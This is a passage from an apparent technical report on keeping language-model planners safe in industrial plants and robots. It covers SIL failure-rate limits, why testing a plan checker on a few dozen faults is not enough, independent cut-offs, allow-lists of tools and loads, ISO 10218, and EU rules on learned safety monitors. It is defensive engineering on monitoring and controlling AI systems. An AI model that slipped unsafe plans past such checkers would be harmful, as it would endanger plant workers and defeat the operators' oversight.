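|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 | Below 1 in 100,000 |
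| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 100 million |

Testing a plan checker on tens of cases cannot show that it meets these rates. If a checker catches all of 50 different injected faults, the formula for small tests shows that its true miss rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%. If the planner writes one unsafe plan a day, the checker could then accept 0.058 of them a day, or about 0.0024 an hour. That is about 240 times the limit for even SIL 1, which allows only 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour. To support SIL 1, the checker would have to catch about 12,500 different faults without a miss.

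Testing alone would not be enough for certification either, because the standard also sets requirements for how developers specify, write and review safety software. A commercial language model can hardly meet these requirements, because nobody can trace its behaviour back to a written specification.

The checker does not have to meet these rates if the independent protection does. Suppose one unsafe plan a year gets past the checker, and a pressure cut-off fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. An accident would occur about once in 1,000 years, provided that the cut-off covers the hazard and its failures are independent of the plan. But if bad plans trigger the cut-off every week, the plant no longer meets the condition that the cut-off be needed at most once a year. Operators should count how often bad plans trigger the cut-off, and stop using the planner if this happens more often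 than the hazard analysis assumed.

### Standards for robots and machinery

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. One part covers the robot, and the other covers the complete installation, including tools, workpieces and surroundings. The new edition also includes requirements for people and robots sharing a workspace, which used to be in a separate document.

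The distinction between robot and installation matters for generated plans because an arm that is acceptable near people when it carries a cardboard box may be dangerous when it carries a blade. If a language model can choose a new tool or object each day, the original risk assessment may not cover the plan. A company can list the tools, loads, speeds and areas that the assessment covers, and use fixed software to reject any plan that goes outside the list. Extending the list would require a new assessment.

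The European Union's new Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partly self-evolving behaviour. A language model that only proposes plans would probably fall outside this category if separate, fixed software performs the safety function. A learned monitor that determines when to stop the machine might fall within it, so a company should find out whether it does before buying one.
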